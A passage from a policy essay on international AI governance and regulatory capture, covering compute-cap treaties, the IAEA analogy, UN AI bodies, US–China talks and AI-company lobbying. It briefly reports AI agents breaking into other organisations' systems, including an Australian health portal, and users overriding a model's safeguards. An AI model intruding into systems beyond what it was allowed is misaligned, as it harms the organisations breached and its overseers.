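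ControlAI would also ban some systems regardless of size, including any that surpass human intelligence at general tasks or that improve other AI systems. An AI Safety Board, advised by a group of scientists, would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown. The plan doesn't include a seat for the public. It also depends on governments adopting it one at a time, so a developer could move to a country that hadn't adopted it. Certification backed by trade restrictions is one way to make that move expensive.

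### A treaty, step by step

Treaty drafts go further and restrict training everywhere. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning AI systems above an agreed level of computing power, and leaves the agency that would enforce the ban to be negotiated. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) works out a similar idea in much more detail. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people go on using existing AI. The draft comes from four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods.

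Scher and colleagues propose an agreement started by the United States and China, which would form its Executive Council. The two countries could admit other states with significant power or influence over AI development to the council. Any other country could join the agreement, but not necessarily the council. They argue that a small council can change the rules quickly, and that no agreement would work without the United States and China.

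Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOPs. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier worked example would need 60 times that much compute for its first stage alone. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOPs would need approval and monitoring, which amounts to licensing. Smaller runs would need no permission.

To enforce the limits, members would have to find the chips, so police and intelligence agencies would trace sales, measure electricity use, question whistleblowers and make surprise inspections. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to these sites, at least until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips themselves.

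Some arithmetic explains why the limit is as low as 16 chips. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second without a break, 16 of them reach 10^22 FLOPs in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. A hidden cluster of that size could therefore break the approval rule quite easily, but would need a long time to train a banned model.

Better algorithms would gradually make these limits ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After a little over four years, a developer could match a model that now takes 10^24 FLOPs with fewer than 10^22, and would need no approval. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Members would check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because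 probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

A country that stayed out could not buy AI chips or chipmaking equipment from members, and it could face economic sanctions and visa bans. If it tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could use "other means at their disposal", a phrase broad enough to cover sabotage or military force.

Suppose a university in Kenya wants 20 H100s to study crop diseases. If Kenya joins, the university must put the chips in a monitored facility, though it can still train small models freely. If Kenya stays out, the university may be unable to buy the chips. Either way, Kenya's government would have had no vote on the 16-chip limit unless the council had given it a seat.

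Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors might learn commercial and military secrets, that the United States would give up its lead, and that governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers. They answer the last point by arguing that without an agreement, superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology. They also concede that governments did not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency.

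Their plan depends on stopping before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once one exists, inspectors must control who runs it as well as who trains the next one, which is far more invasive. They wrote in November 2025, before Mythos showed its hacking abilities and before OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems. A treaty signed now would probably need some of the controls they hoped to avoid.

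### The nuclear comparison

People who propose an IAEA for AI can draw on a long record of nuclear verification. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over 50 years of international monitoring and more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements. Rival governments were able to count each other's missiles despite their distrust.

The IAEA's record also includes failures. North Korea joined the agency in 1974 and left in 1994, as Quartz recounts, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. By 2019 the agency's director general was complaining that budget cuts and the spread of nuclear technology made it hard to keep up with inspections. An agency can usually report that a country has expelled its inspectors, but it needs the help of powerful governments to do anything more.

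Inspectors can monitor some of the computing used for frontier AI because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips, few companies make those chips, and large data centres use a great deal of electricity. They can count chips, much as IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium.

Counting chips does not show how they are being used, since the same chip can be used to answer customers' questions and later to train a banned model. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) therefore considers inspections of code and data centres, and hardware that would automatically alert an international authority to unauthorised code. Developers would worry that inspectors might copy their methods, and governments would worry more if the data centre also did military work. Treaty inspectors would also have to satisfy rival governments, unlike a domestic regulator, which can order a company to open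 its records.

A trained model is also harder to contain than uranium. If someone steals uranium, the owner has less of it and can notice the loss, but a thief who copies a model's parameters leaves the original in place and can run the copy with far fewer chips than it took to train. Thresholds are also harder to set, because the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds every year, while the uranium needed for a bomb does not. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the literature, reports that scholars see diffuse, fast-changing software as harder to monitor than nuclear material. Where verification is impossible, some of them recommend norms and confidence-building measures, which are useful but don't stop a government that wants to cheat.

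I think membership is the most troubling part of the nuclear comparison. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons because they had tested them before 1967. The other members promise never to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise, which many of them consider broken, that the five will negotiate towards disarmament. The same five have permanent seats on the UN Security Council, where each can veto a penalty against itself. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty.

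*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a proposal by the researcher Haydn Belfield for a non-proliferation treaty for the most advanced AI chips. The treaty could reproduce the old division if countries that already had large data centres kept them and everyone else promised not to build any. The plan from Scher and colleagues is fairer in that its ban on large training runs also covers the United States and China, but its decision-making is less fair because the two founders would control the council. A smaller country that suspected one founder of cheating would have to rely on the other to act.

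### What the United Nations can do

The UN General Assembly agreed by consensus in August 2025 to create two bodies that include far more countries. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI closely resembles the commission that Ho and colleagues described. According to the United Nations, its 40 members, 19 women and 21 men, come from all five UN regions, with at most two from any country. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, one of Ho's co-authors, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

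The panel publishes an annual report and shorter briefs on the risks, benefits and effects of non-military AI. It can't make rules, enforce standards or tell governments which policy to choose. Members serve as individuals, so a Nigerian scientist on the panel doesn't speak for Nigeria.

The United States opposed even the scientific panel. It asked for a recorded vote on the appointments in February 2026 and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Its delegate called the panel and the associated conference a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Even so, IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* describes a list of appointees that includes two US nominations. The 117 governments could appoint the scientists, but they couldn't make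 the United States, which has most of the leading developers, act on what the scientists find.

Governments also disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have some part in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any such influence. Government control can distort the science, but a country with few AI scientists may have no other way to get its concerns onto the agenda. There was wide agreement on protecting the panel from large technology companies, but Oweke notes that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at such firms in the United States.

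The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly conference with no regulatory power. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk! by three scholars of law and AI governance, reports that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended the first one in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It also reports that the European Union, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law, while the statement from the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. Delegates often asked for more coordination but said little about where governments should deal with threats to peace and security. The recurring theme was access to AI technology, which *Dialogue as Governance* suggests might produce real commitments.

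This is quite far from the licensing debate in Washington. A government whose hospitals and schools can't afford good models may care more about the Collaborative than about the Governance Organization. If the countries that want licensing offered no help with access, they would be asking other countries to help enforce limits on a technology those countries barely have.

South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair the next Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. They must also hold talks between governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities, as the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains. These talks could eventually lead to standards, but the chairs of the first Dialogue reported that governments still differed over the scope, priorities and form of any institutions.

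### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two countries with the most power over frontier AI, have preferred to talk to each other. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The White House said a meeting would take place by November. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, gave much the same account, though only the White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

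Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other. The channel could still prevent a war if, say, an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid and Beijing mistook it for an attack. But it only helps the two governments talk after something has gone wrong, and does nothing to stop either country from releasing such a model.

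Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and rejected global rules, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The principle is important, but it would not limit the training or sale of AI models.

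Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, and that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the best that China could buy under licence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had tightened its limits on advanced chips that week, including chips in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. Data-centre owners in other countries therefore had to deal with a rule their own governments had no part in making. The United States and China also seem unlikely to open their data centres to each other's inspectors soon, while the United States is trying to keep the best chips from China. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

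### The governments outside

In *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, written two days after the White House accord, James Görgen (2026) argued that governments of the Global South, broadly the developing countries, were onlookers while the laboratories and the US government settled who would have authority over AI. The complaint also applies to some rich countries. Australia, for example, had no place in the companies' standards project or the US–China incident channel. Görgen recounts how an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

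Two coalitions of civil-society groups from the Global South had made a broader case in July, in the *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (Association for Progressive Communications, 2026). They say that a few American and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, while people in the South supply badly paid labour, minerals, land, energy and water. They want publicly owned computing power for the world, and responsibilities that vary with each country's circumstances, as in climate agreements. A cap on training would do little about any of this, even though the models it would cover are made with those minerals and that labour.

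Defenders of a small club reply that only a few states host frontier developers. If those states agree, they can stop most dangerous training runs, and adding 160 more governments to the negotiations could delay a decision for years. Ho and colleagues accept that a small group of frontier states may have to act first on urgent risks, but warn that clubs can make it harder to bring in other countries later.

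Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without restraining anyone else, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. A club can therefore gain some time, but it then needs help from countries that may resent how it treated them. An Indonesian official is more likely to report a hidden data centre if Indonesia helped to write the rule against it.

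In June 2026, the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government, alleging that its Canadian teams' loss of access had seriously hurt its business.

No international conference could have acted in 90 minutes. If the reports that users could override Fable's safeguards and generate cyberattacks were right, the order may well have made Canadian hospitals safer. But Canada's government had no part in the decision, and a Canadian company that depended on the model had no warning. The order was also aimed at foreigners as the risk, and Americans lost access only as a side effect.

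This was one government acting alone, and a group of several might behave better. Each member would have to persuade the others, which might stop a decision made out of spite. A group of only the United States and China would offer less protection, because the two could trade away other countries' interests. For instance, they could agree to limit exports of powerful models to everyone else while still using them themselves.

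An international AI agency could act quickly and still give many countries a say. The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members. The board designates some of them from the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and a conference of all member states elects the rest with attention to region. An AI agency could let a few frontier states suspend a model for 30 days, then require a similar board to confirm or lift the suspension. Countries that lost access could demand reasons and a hearing. The frontier states might refuse this check, and nobody could force them to accept it, but they would have to explain why they needed a permanent power when urgency is an argument only for a temporary one.

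Even a well-designed board would represent governments. Suppose a woman in Nairobi filters violent material for an AI company. Kenya's delegate might defend her interests, or might say nothing because the government wants the company to keep hiring. Kenya's membership would help her much more if workers' delegates could vote separately from the government's, as they do at the International Labour Organization.

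## Do AI companies shape the rules they are asked to obey?

AI companies try to influence the rules on frontier models by lobbying officials, funding election campaigns and publishing plans for Congress to copy. *Regulatory capture* is a more serious charge, that an industry has steered regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. Gary Marcus warned of it at the 2023 Senate hearing. In September 2026 David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that if the companies insisted on their own regulatory framework, it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture". Erick Erickson quotes him approvingly in *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News.

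### How an industry captures its regulator

The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), where he argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and has it run mainly for its own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. Governments, unlike companies, can forbid a rival to operate, and an established industry may prefer this to money. A subsidy for oil refiners would attract new refiners who claimed a share of it, so the existing ones did better out of limits on imported oil. Stigler also cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new major airline to start since its creation in 1938.

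Voters put up with this because each of them loses little. Stigler estimated that the oil quotas cost $5 billion a year or more, about $25 for each American at the time. Hardly anyone would study oil policy to save $25, but a refiner could make a fortune from the quotas.

Stigler also tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Across the country, limits were higher where farmers owned many trucks, where railways mostly carried freight over distances too long for trucks at the time, and where the roads were good. These three factors explained half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter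 for six-wheel trucks. The limits therefore seem to reflect the influence of the railways, but also that of farmers and the public's interest in undamaged roads.

An industry doesn't need to bribe anyone to get this kind of influence. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked experts how AI companies were going about it in the United States. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities and think tanks, including a few in Europe, and contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewees most often named these channels:

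| Channel | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies influence which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists meet officials in private, at dinners and at briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund researchers or lend them computing power, and the researchers influence policy | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold facts that officials need, or release only the favourable ones | 9 |
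| Status | Officials defer to executives' technical reputation, or want to be close to them | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence the press, which influences officials | 7 |

Control of information matters so much because regulators can't easily find out how a model was trained or what it did in private tests. Interviewees mentioned how little OpenAI had disclosed about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models. Status is a subtler influence, which can lead officials to discount most critics before hearing them. One interviewee said that executives who opposed regulation dismissed outside experts as out of date and praised "the builders", who supposedly understood AI too well to be afraid of it.

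People also move between government and AI companies. Cédric O, a former senior French official known for criticising the technology industry, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. Interviewees disagreed about how much such moves mattered in early 2024. Some expected many more once there were rules to enforce. One of them reasoned that companies would be eager to hire the people who wrote the first AI rules, who would have many contacts.

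These counts reflect what 17 sets of experts believed and don't measure how far any channel changed a law. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured US policy. Unlike Stigler, most worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition.

### What would count as proof

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission would become more inclined to take "the business and railroad view of things" as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured their regulator, but Carpenter and Moss (2014) observe in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that it shows only that one man with a stake in the matter expected this to happen.

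They think people diagnose capture far too readily, and ask anyone who alleges it to do three things:

- Give an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong.
- Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
- Show that the industry meant to cause the move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter and Moss require proof of intent before they call something regulatory capture. This is a much stricter test than Stigler's, which inferred a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. Almost any regulation makes somebody richer, so a search for winners nearly always succeeds. An industry can also gain from a rule by accident, or because the rule is good for everyone. Carpenter and Moss admit that their test will miss some real cases.

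They also distinguish two degrees of capture. Under *weak capture*, industry influence makes a regulation worse, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under *strong capture*, the public would be better off abolishing the regulation or completely replacing both it and the agency. Evidence that an AI company softened a testing rule is therefore not by itself a reason to scrap the rule.

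The public interest is especially hard to define for frontier AI. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests defining it by the statutes Congress has passed, so that capture would mean industry moving policy away from what Congress intended. But Congress has passed no statute on the release of frontier models. When Wei and colleagues asked what AI regulation should achieve, they received 14 different goals, from preventing harm to economic competitiveness. Someone who cares most about privacy might see a rule that covers only catastrophes as a win for industry lobbyists, while someone who fears a pandemic might find it sensible.

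### Whose comments change rules

Researchers have measured influence most directly in the public comments that US agencies collect before they issue a rule. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), compared about 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 with almost 1,700 comments on them. Agencies changed their final rules in the direction businesses asked for, but other commenters had no such effect. Businesses had more influence when they made up a larger share of the commenters. This is good evidence that the rules shifted towards industry, though some of the changes may have improved them.

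*Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006), a related study of 40 rules and 1,444 comments, found that interest groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention. Attention from the president made no such difference. This is mildly reassuring about a first law on frontier AI, which Congress would watch closely, but less so about later revisions of a testing standard, when most members of Congress will have stopped paying attention.

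Companies get another chance to influence a rule when the White House reviews it. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 regulations at this stage and found that a rule was more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had. Mark and Scher's proposal to exempt AI licensing from both White House review and public comment would therefore close a route that seems to favour business, but also one that anybody can use.

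*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) counted the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses, which mostly cited websites. This doesn't fit one theory of capture, which predicts that companies will swamp regulators with technical evidence that nobody else can match. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited about 70% more sources than individual companies and relied much more on legal and government sources, so companies may leave the careful argument to their associations.

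Tran and colleagues conclude that companies probably don't capture AI policy through comments alone. But they measured what people sent to agencies, not what the agencies did with it. Even when an agency cites a comment, it may only be building a record for court. Tran and colleagues describe Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text.

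Tran and colleagues started with 13,698 comments and discarded 10,452 that were probably too short to contain much substance, including 8,327 from individuals. This was reasonable in a study of citations, but regulators seem to have similar preferences. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, which the paper cites, respondents valued comments with data and technical recommendations. An illustrator can submit one paragraph about losing work to an image generator, but officials find that kind of comment least useful.

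### Two laws that companies tried to change

Lobbying usually happens in private, so outsiders seldom see what a company asked for. The EU's AI Act is an exception, because in June 2023 Billy Perrigo of *Time* published documents that the magazine had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. They show that in 2022 OpenAI argued to European officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as "high risk", a category with heavy legal duties. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out earlier wording that could have put these systems in that category. In May 2023, Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency.

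The documents prove that OpenAI lobbied and what it wanted. They don't prove that it caused the change, since Google and Microsoft had lobbied on the same point. The companies also didn't escape regulation, because the final Act imposed specific duties on providers of general-purpose models. Some in the industry opposed some of those duties. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising its compute thresholds.

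AI companies were divided over California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and they would have faced liability for catastrophes. An early version would also have created a state office to oversee frontier models and let the attorney general sue before any harm had happened. In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, including by removing the office and most of the power to sue before harm. In August the legislature dropped the office and narrowed that power. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

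OpenAI still opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should make such rules. Google and Meta also opposed it, while Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

The August amendments are a clearer example of influence than the veto. Anthropic asked for specific changes, and legislators made most of them within weeks. Several companies wanted the veto, but so did some academics and members of Congress, and the governor gave a reason that someone could believe without being lobbied. Whether the amendments harmed the public depends on how much good the state office would have done. Anthropic could argue that it helped a workable bill get through the legislature, while a critic could answer that the company removed the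 official who might have stopped a dangerous release.

### Lobbyists and campaign money

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Fortune (2026) calculated that six companies (Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI) employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

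The companies that build frontier models spent less on lobbying than the older technology companies, but their spending was growing quickly. Anthropic spent $1.97 million in the second quarter and OpenAI $1.2 million (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic's lobbyists worked on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). In the third quarter OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year before, according to the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group (*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*). Meta alone spent $5.9 million (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

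These totals measure effort and access, and a company that paid for a hundred meetings may not have changed any policy. The totals also include lobbying on chips, government contracts and many other subjects.

People in the AI industry funded both sides of the fight over regulation in the 2026 midterms, so the head of one pro-regulation group was exaggerating when they told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traced the spending of two networks of super PACs, which are groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. OpenAI's president and investors in OpenAI funded one network, Leading the Future. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported that it wanted to block state AI rules and punish legislators who promoted them. The rival network,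 Public First, says it supports tighter regulation, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the money did not go to elections.

Together the networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this on one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's RAISE Act, who lost in June. Because both sides spent heavily, his defeat doesn't show how much the money mattered, and Bores thought it had drawn more attention to AI.

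The networks then became more cautious. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races, which Sledge attributes to the public's growing dislike of AI. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and had $34 million left. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost in November.

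The spending seems to have won fairly few seats. It may have had more effect on politicians who were never targeted. A legislator in another state who watched the campaign against Bores might drop a bill like his, and spending records would not show it.

### Tests that companies help to write

Companies can also influence how a law is carried out after it passes. Suppose Congress requires every frontier model to pass a test showing that it will not help anyone make a pathogen. The requirement treats all developers alike, but an agency then designs the test with the leading companies, because they know the most about the models.

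If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts on average, testers who make 100 attempts have about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of never seeing one. With 3,000 attempts, that chance falls to about 5%. The model will therefore probably pass the shorter test and fail the longer one. A company could give a respectable reason for preferring 100 attempts, such as the cost of having biologists read the answers, and the number would appear in a technical annex that few legislators would read.

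OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI, the government's testing unit, develop its measurements with the companies it measures. Khan's review warned that this could amount to an industry regime. OpenAI also wants institutions that keep updating their standards, and Khan argues that any such body has discretion and so remains "continuously open to influence by the most technically capable party before it". The blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. Anyone who helps CAISI define it will therefore help decide when those rules apply.

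Wei and colleagues heard similar worries about measurement. One interviewee said that companies preferred to argue in the "technical weeds", where they had better figures and more people to produce them. Another thought this turned a political question, in which many groups had a stake, into a technical one for specialists. If the agency asks only how many attempts a pathogen test should include, a content moderator has nothing to contribute, and the agency may never consider whether the developer should also have to report on moderators' working conditions.

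Companies can also influence regulation by setting their own standards early. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of promises about testing and safeguards, in 2023. Experts told Wei and colleagues that such voluntary policies can set the agenda for regulation. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which the leading ones had already been writing. This might be regulatory capture, or the legislature might have sensibly adopted a practice that worked.

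### The companies' defence

Defenders of industry involvement point out that much of the expertise is in the companies, so a regulator that refused to talk to them would write bad tests. Wei and colleagues agree that some industry participation is both inevitable and desirable. But governments can choose how much to depend on the companies. Khan argues that the US government could acquire the model access, methods and staff it lacks and evaluate models on its own, so writing the tests jointly saves time but is not necessary. Wei and colleagues also recommend building up technical expertise in civil society, so that officials can consult people outside the industry.

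The companies also oppose one another. Meta and Nvidia fought the federal supervisor that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wanted, and the two super PAC networks spent millions on opposite sides. A company is less likely to mislead an agency if a rival with equally good engineers is ready to correct it. This protection is weaker where the rivals agree. None of them has much reason to propose that a licence should depend on what a developer pays its data workers, so their disputes are unlikely to raise that question with officials.

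Some companies have asked for government powers that would bind them. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that governments should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed to meet high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. Axios expected the proposal to bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

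Erickson made that accusation in September, after Amodei proposed that the major companies slow down together and give outside evaluators desks in their offices. Erickson argues that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit, while liability grows with the harm a product does and would cost Anthropic far more. Erickson finds it significant that Amodei's essay asked for audits and didn't mention liability. The point about cost has some merit, and the next section discusses how such costs affect new competitors. But the essay's omission of liability proves little, because the framework Anthropic published in June would still let people bring claims under state law.

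A company that requests regulation may have several motives at once. Wei and colleagues heard that some companies sincerely put public safety first, and that others want the law to require what they already do, so that rivals have to spend money catching up. A company also risks little by requesting regulation that Congress is unlikely to pass. Anthropic has given millions to a group that supports regulation, which is better evidence of sincerity than an essay because it costs the company money. But even a sincere company can be wrong about which rules would serve the public.

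Even if a central AI regulator kept AI companies at a distance, other groups might try to capture it. Ball points out that advanced AI threatens other well-organised groups, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry. They might use a safety licence to hold back a model that was safe but competed with them.

### Does the evidence meet the standard?

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) argue in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that capture is already widespread and threatens the rule of law. They searched news coverage of major international AI events for known methods of corporate influence and found 249 instances of 27 patterns. Some of these patterns are familiar from the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. Among the most common were attempts to control how people talk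 about AI, and companies breaking or stretching laws on privacy, copyright, competition and labour.

This evidence is useful and covers far more of companies' conduct than lobbying records do. It doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, because an attempt to influence policy may fail. A company that ignores a privacy law has done something wrong, but it hasn't captured the regulator unless it also got the regulator to ignore the violation.

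American policy in 2026 doesn't look like strong capture by the frontier developers, though an administration can be hostile to particular companies and still give the industry much of what it wants. The government forced Anthropic's models out of public use in June and got OpenAI to delay a release two weeks later. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission sent both companies subpoenas in October about their security incidents. In the same month, however, the White House continued with voluntary self-policing and gave a new task force 120 days to assess the risks of AI.

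The September collapse of the plan for a federal supervisor probably comes closest to meeting all three requirements. One could plausibly argue that the public needs an authority independent of developers to check the most dangerous models. Policy moved from a supervised standards body to an accord under which auditors report to the companies' own boards. Zuckerberg and Huang had objected publicly before the White House changed course. But the administration itself dislikes regulation, so nobody has shown how much the two men's opposition contributed.

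Sacks and Erickson would say that the public interest lay in resisting the standards body, as Meta did, because a body that the leading laboratories paid for and helped design would itself have been a form of capture. Both sides can show that the industry acted and that the result suited part of it. They can't settle who captured policy until they agree on what that policy would have been without capture.

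Documents show what the companies did and intended on SB 1047 and the AI Act, and both texts changed in the companies' favour. It is still unclear whether those changes left the public worse off, and how much of the change to the AI Act was due to OpenAI. Researchers could better judge a company's influence if governments published dated drafts of a rule and a record of who met the drafters between drafts. *Time* could compare OpenAI's requests with the European text only because the Commission had to release the documents. Nobody outside the government and the participating companies can make the same comparison for the framework that the Trump administration finished in August 2026, because the administration has kept it secret.

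## Would a licence protect the companies that already lead?

A licence could favour the leading companies even if none of them had helped to write it. Critics usually argue that compliance costs about the same whatever a company's size, and so takes a larger share of a small company's money. They also argue that established companies know this and can push the cost up. In their view, developers of open-weight models are even worse off, because they can't comply at all with rules that assume a developer still controls its model after release.

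The most cynical-sounding claim, that established companies push costs up, has a precedent in another industry. In 1980 American makers of steel electrical conduit faced a new plastic rival, which needed approval in a fire-safety code that many states and cities copied into law. The steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the plastic product, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988, in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, the Supreme Court refused to protect this as ordinary lobbying. The steel makers' safety argument, that burning plastic gives off toxic fumes, made their motives harder to judge. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building could face the same temptation.

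### The advocates

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, gave one of the fullest versions of the argument in July 2023. His essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* responded to the licensing paper that Anderljung and colleagues had published that month. Howard argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model is safe without knowing what people will do with it, just as nobody can for a computer. A rule that demanded such a guarantee would in practice stop anyone from releasing the full model. The companies that trained the models would keep the full versions, and everyone else would get restricted products. Licensing would therefore end up "concentrating power in unsustainable ways".

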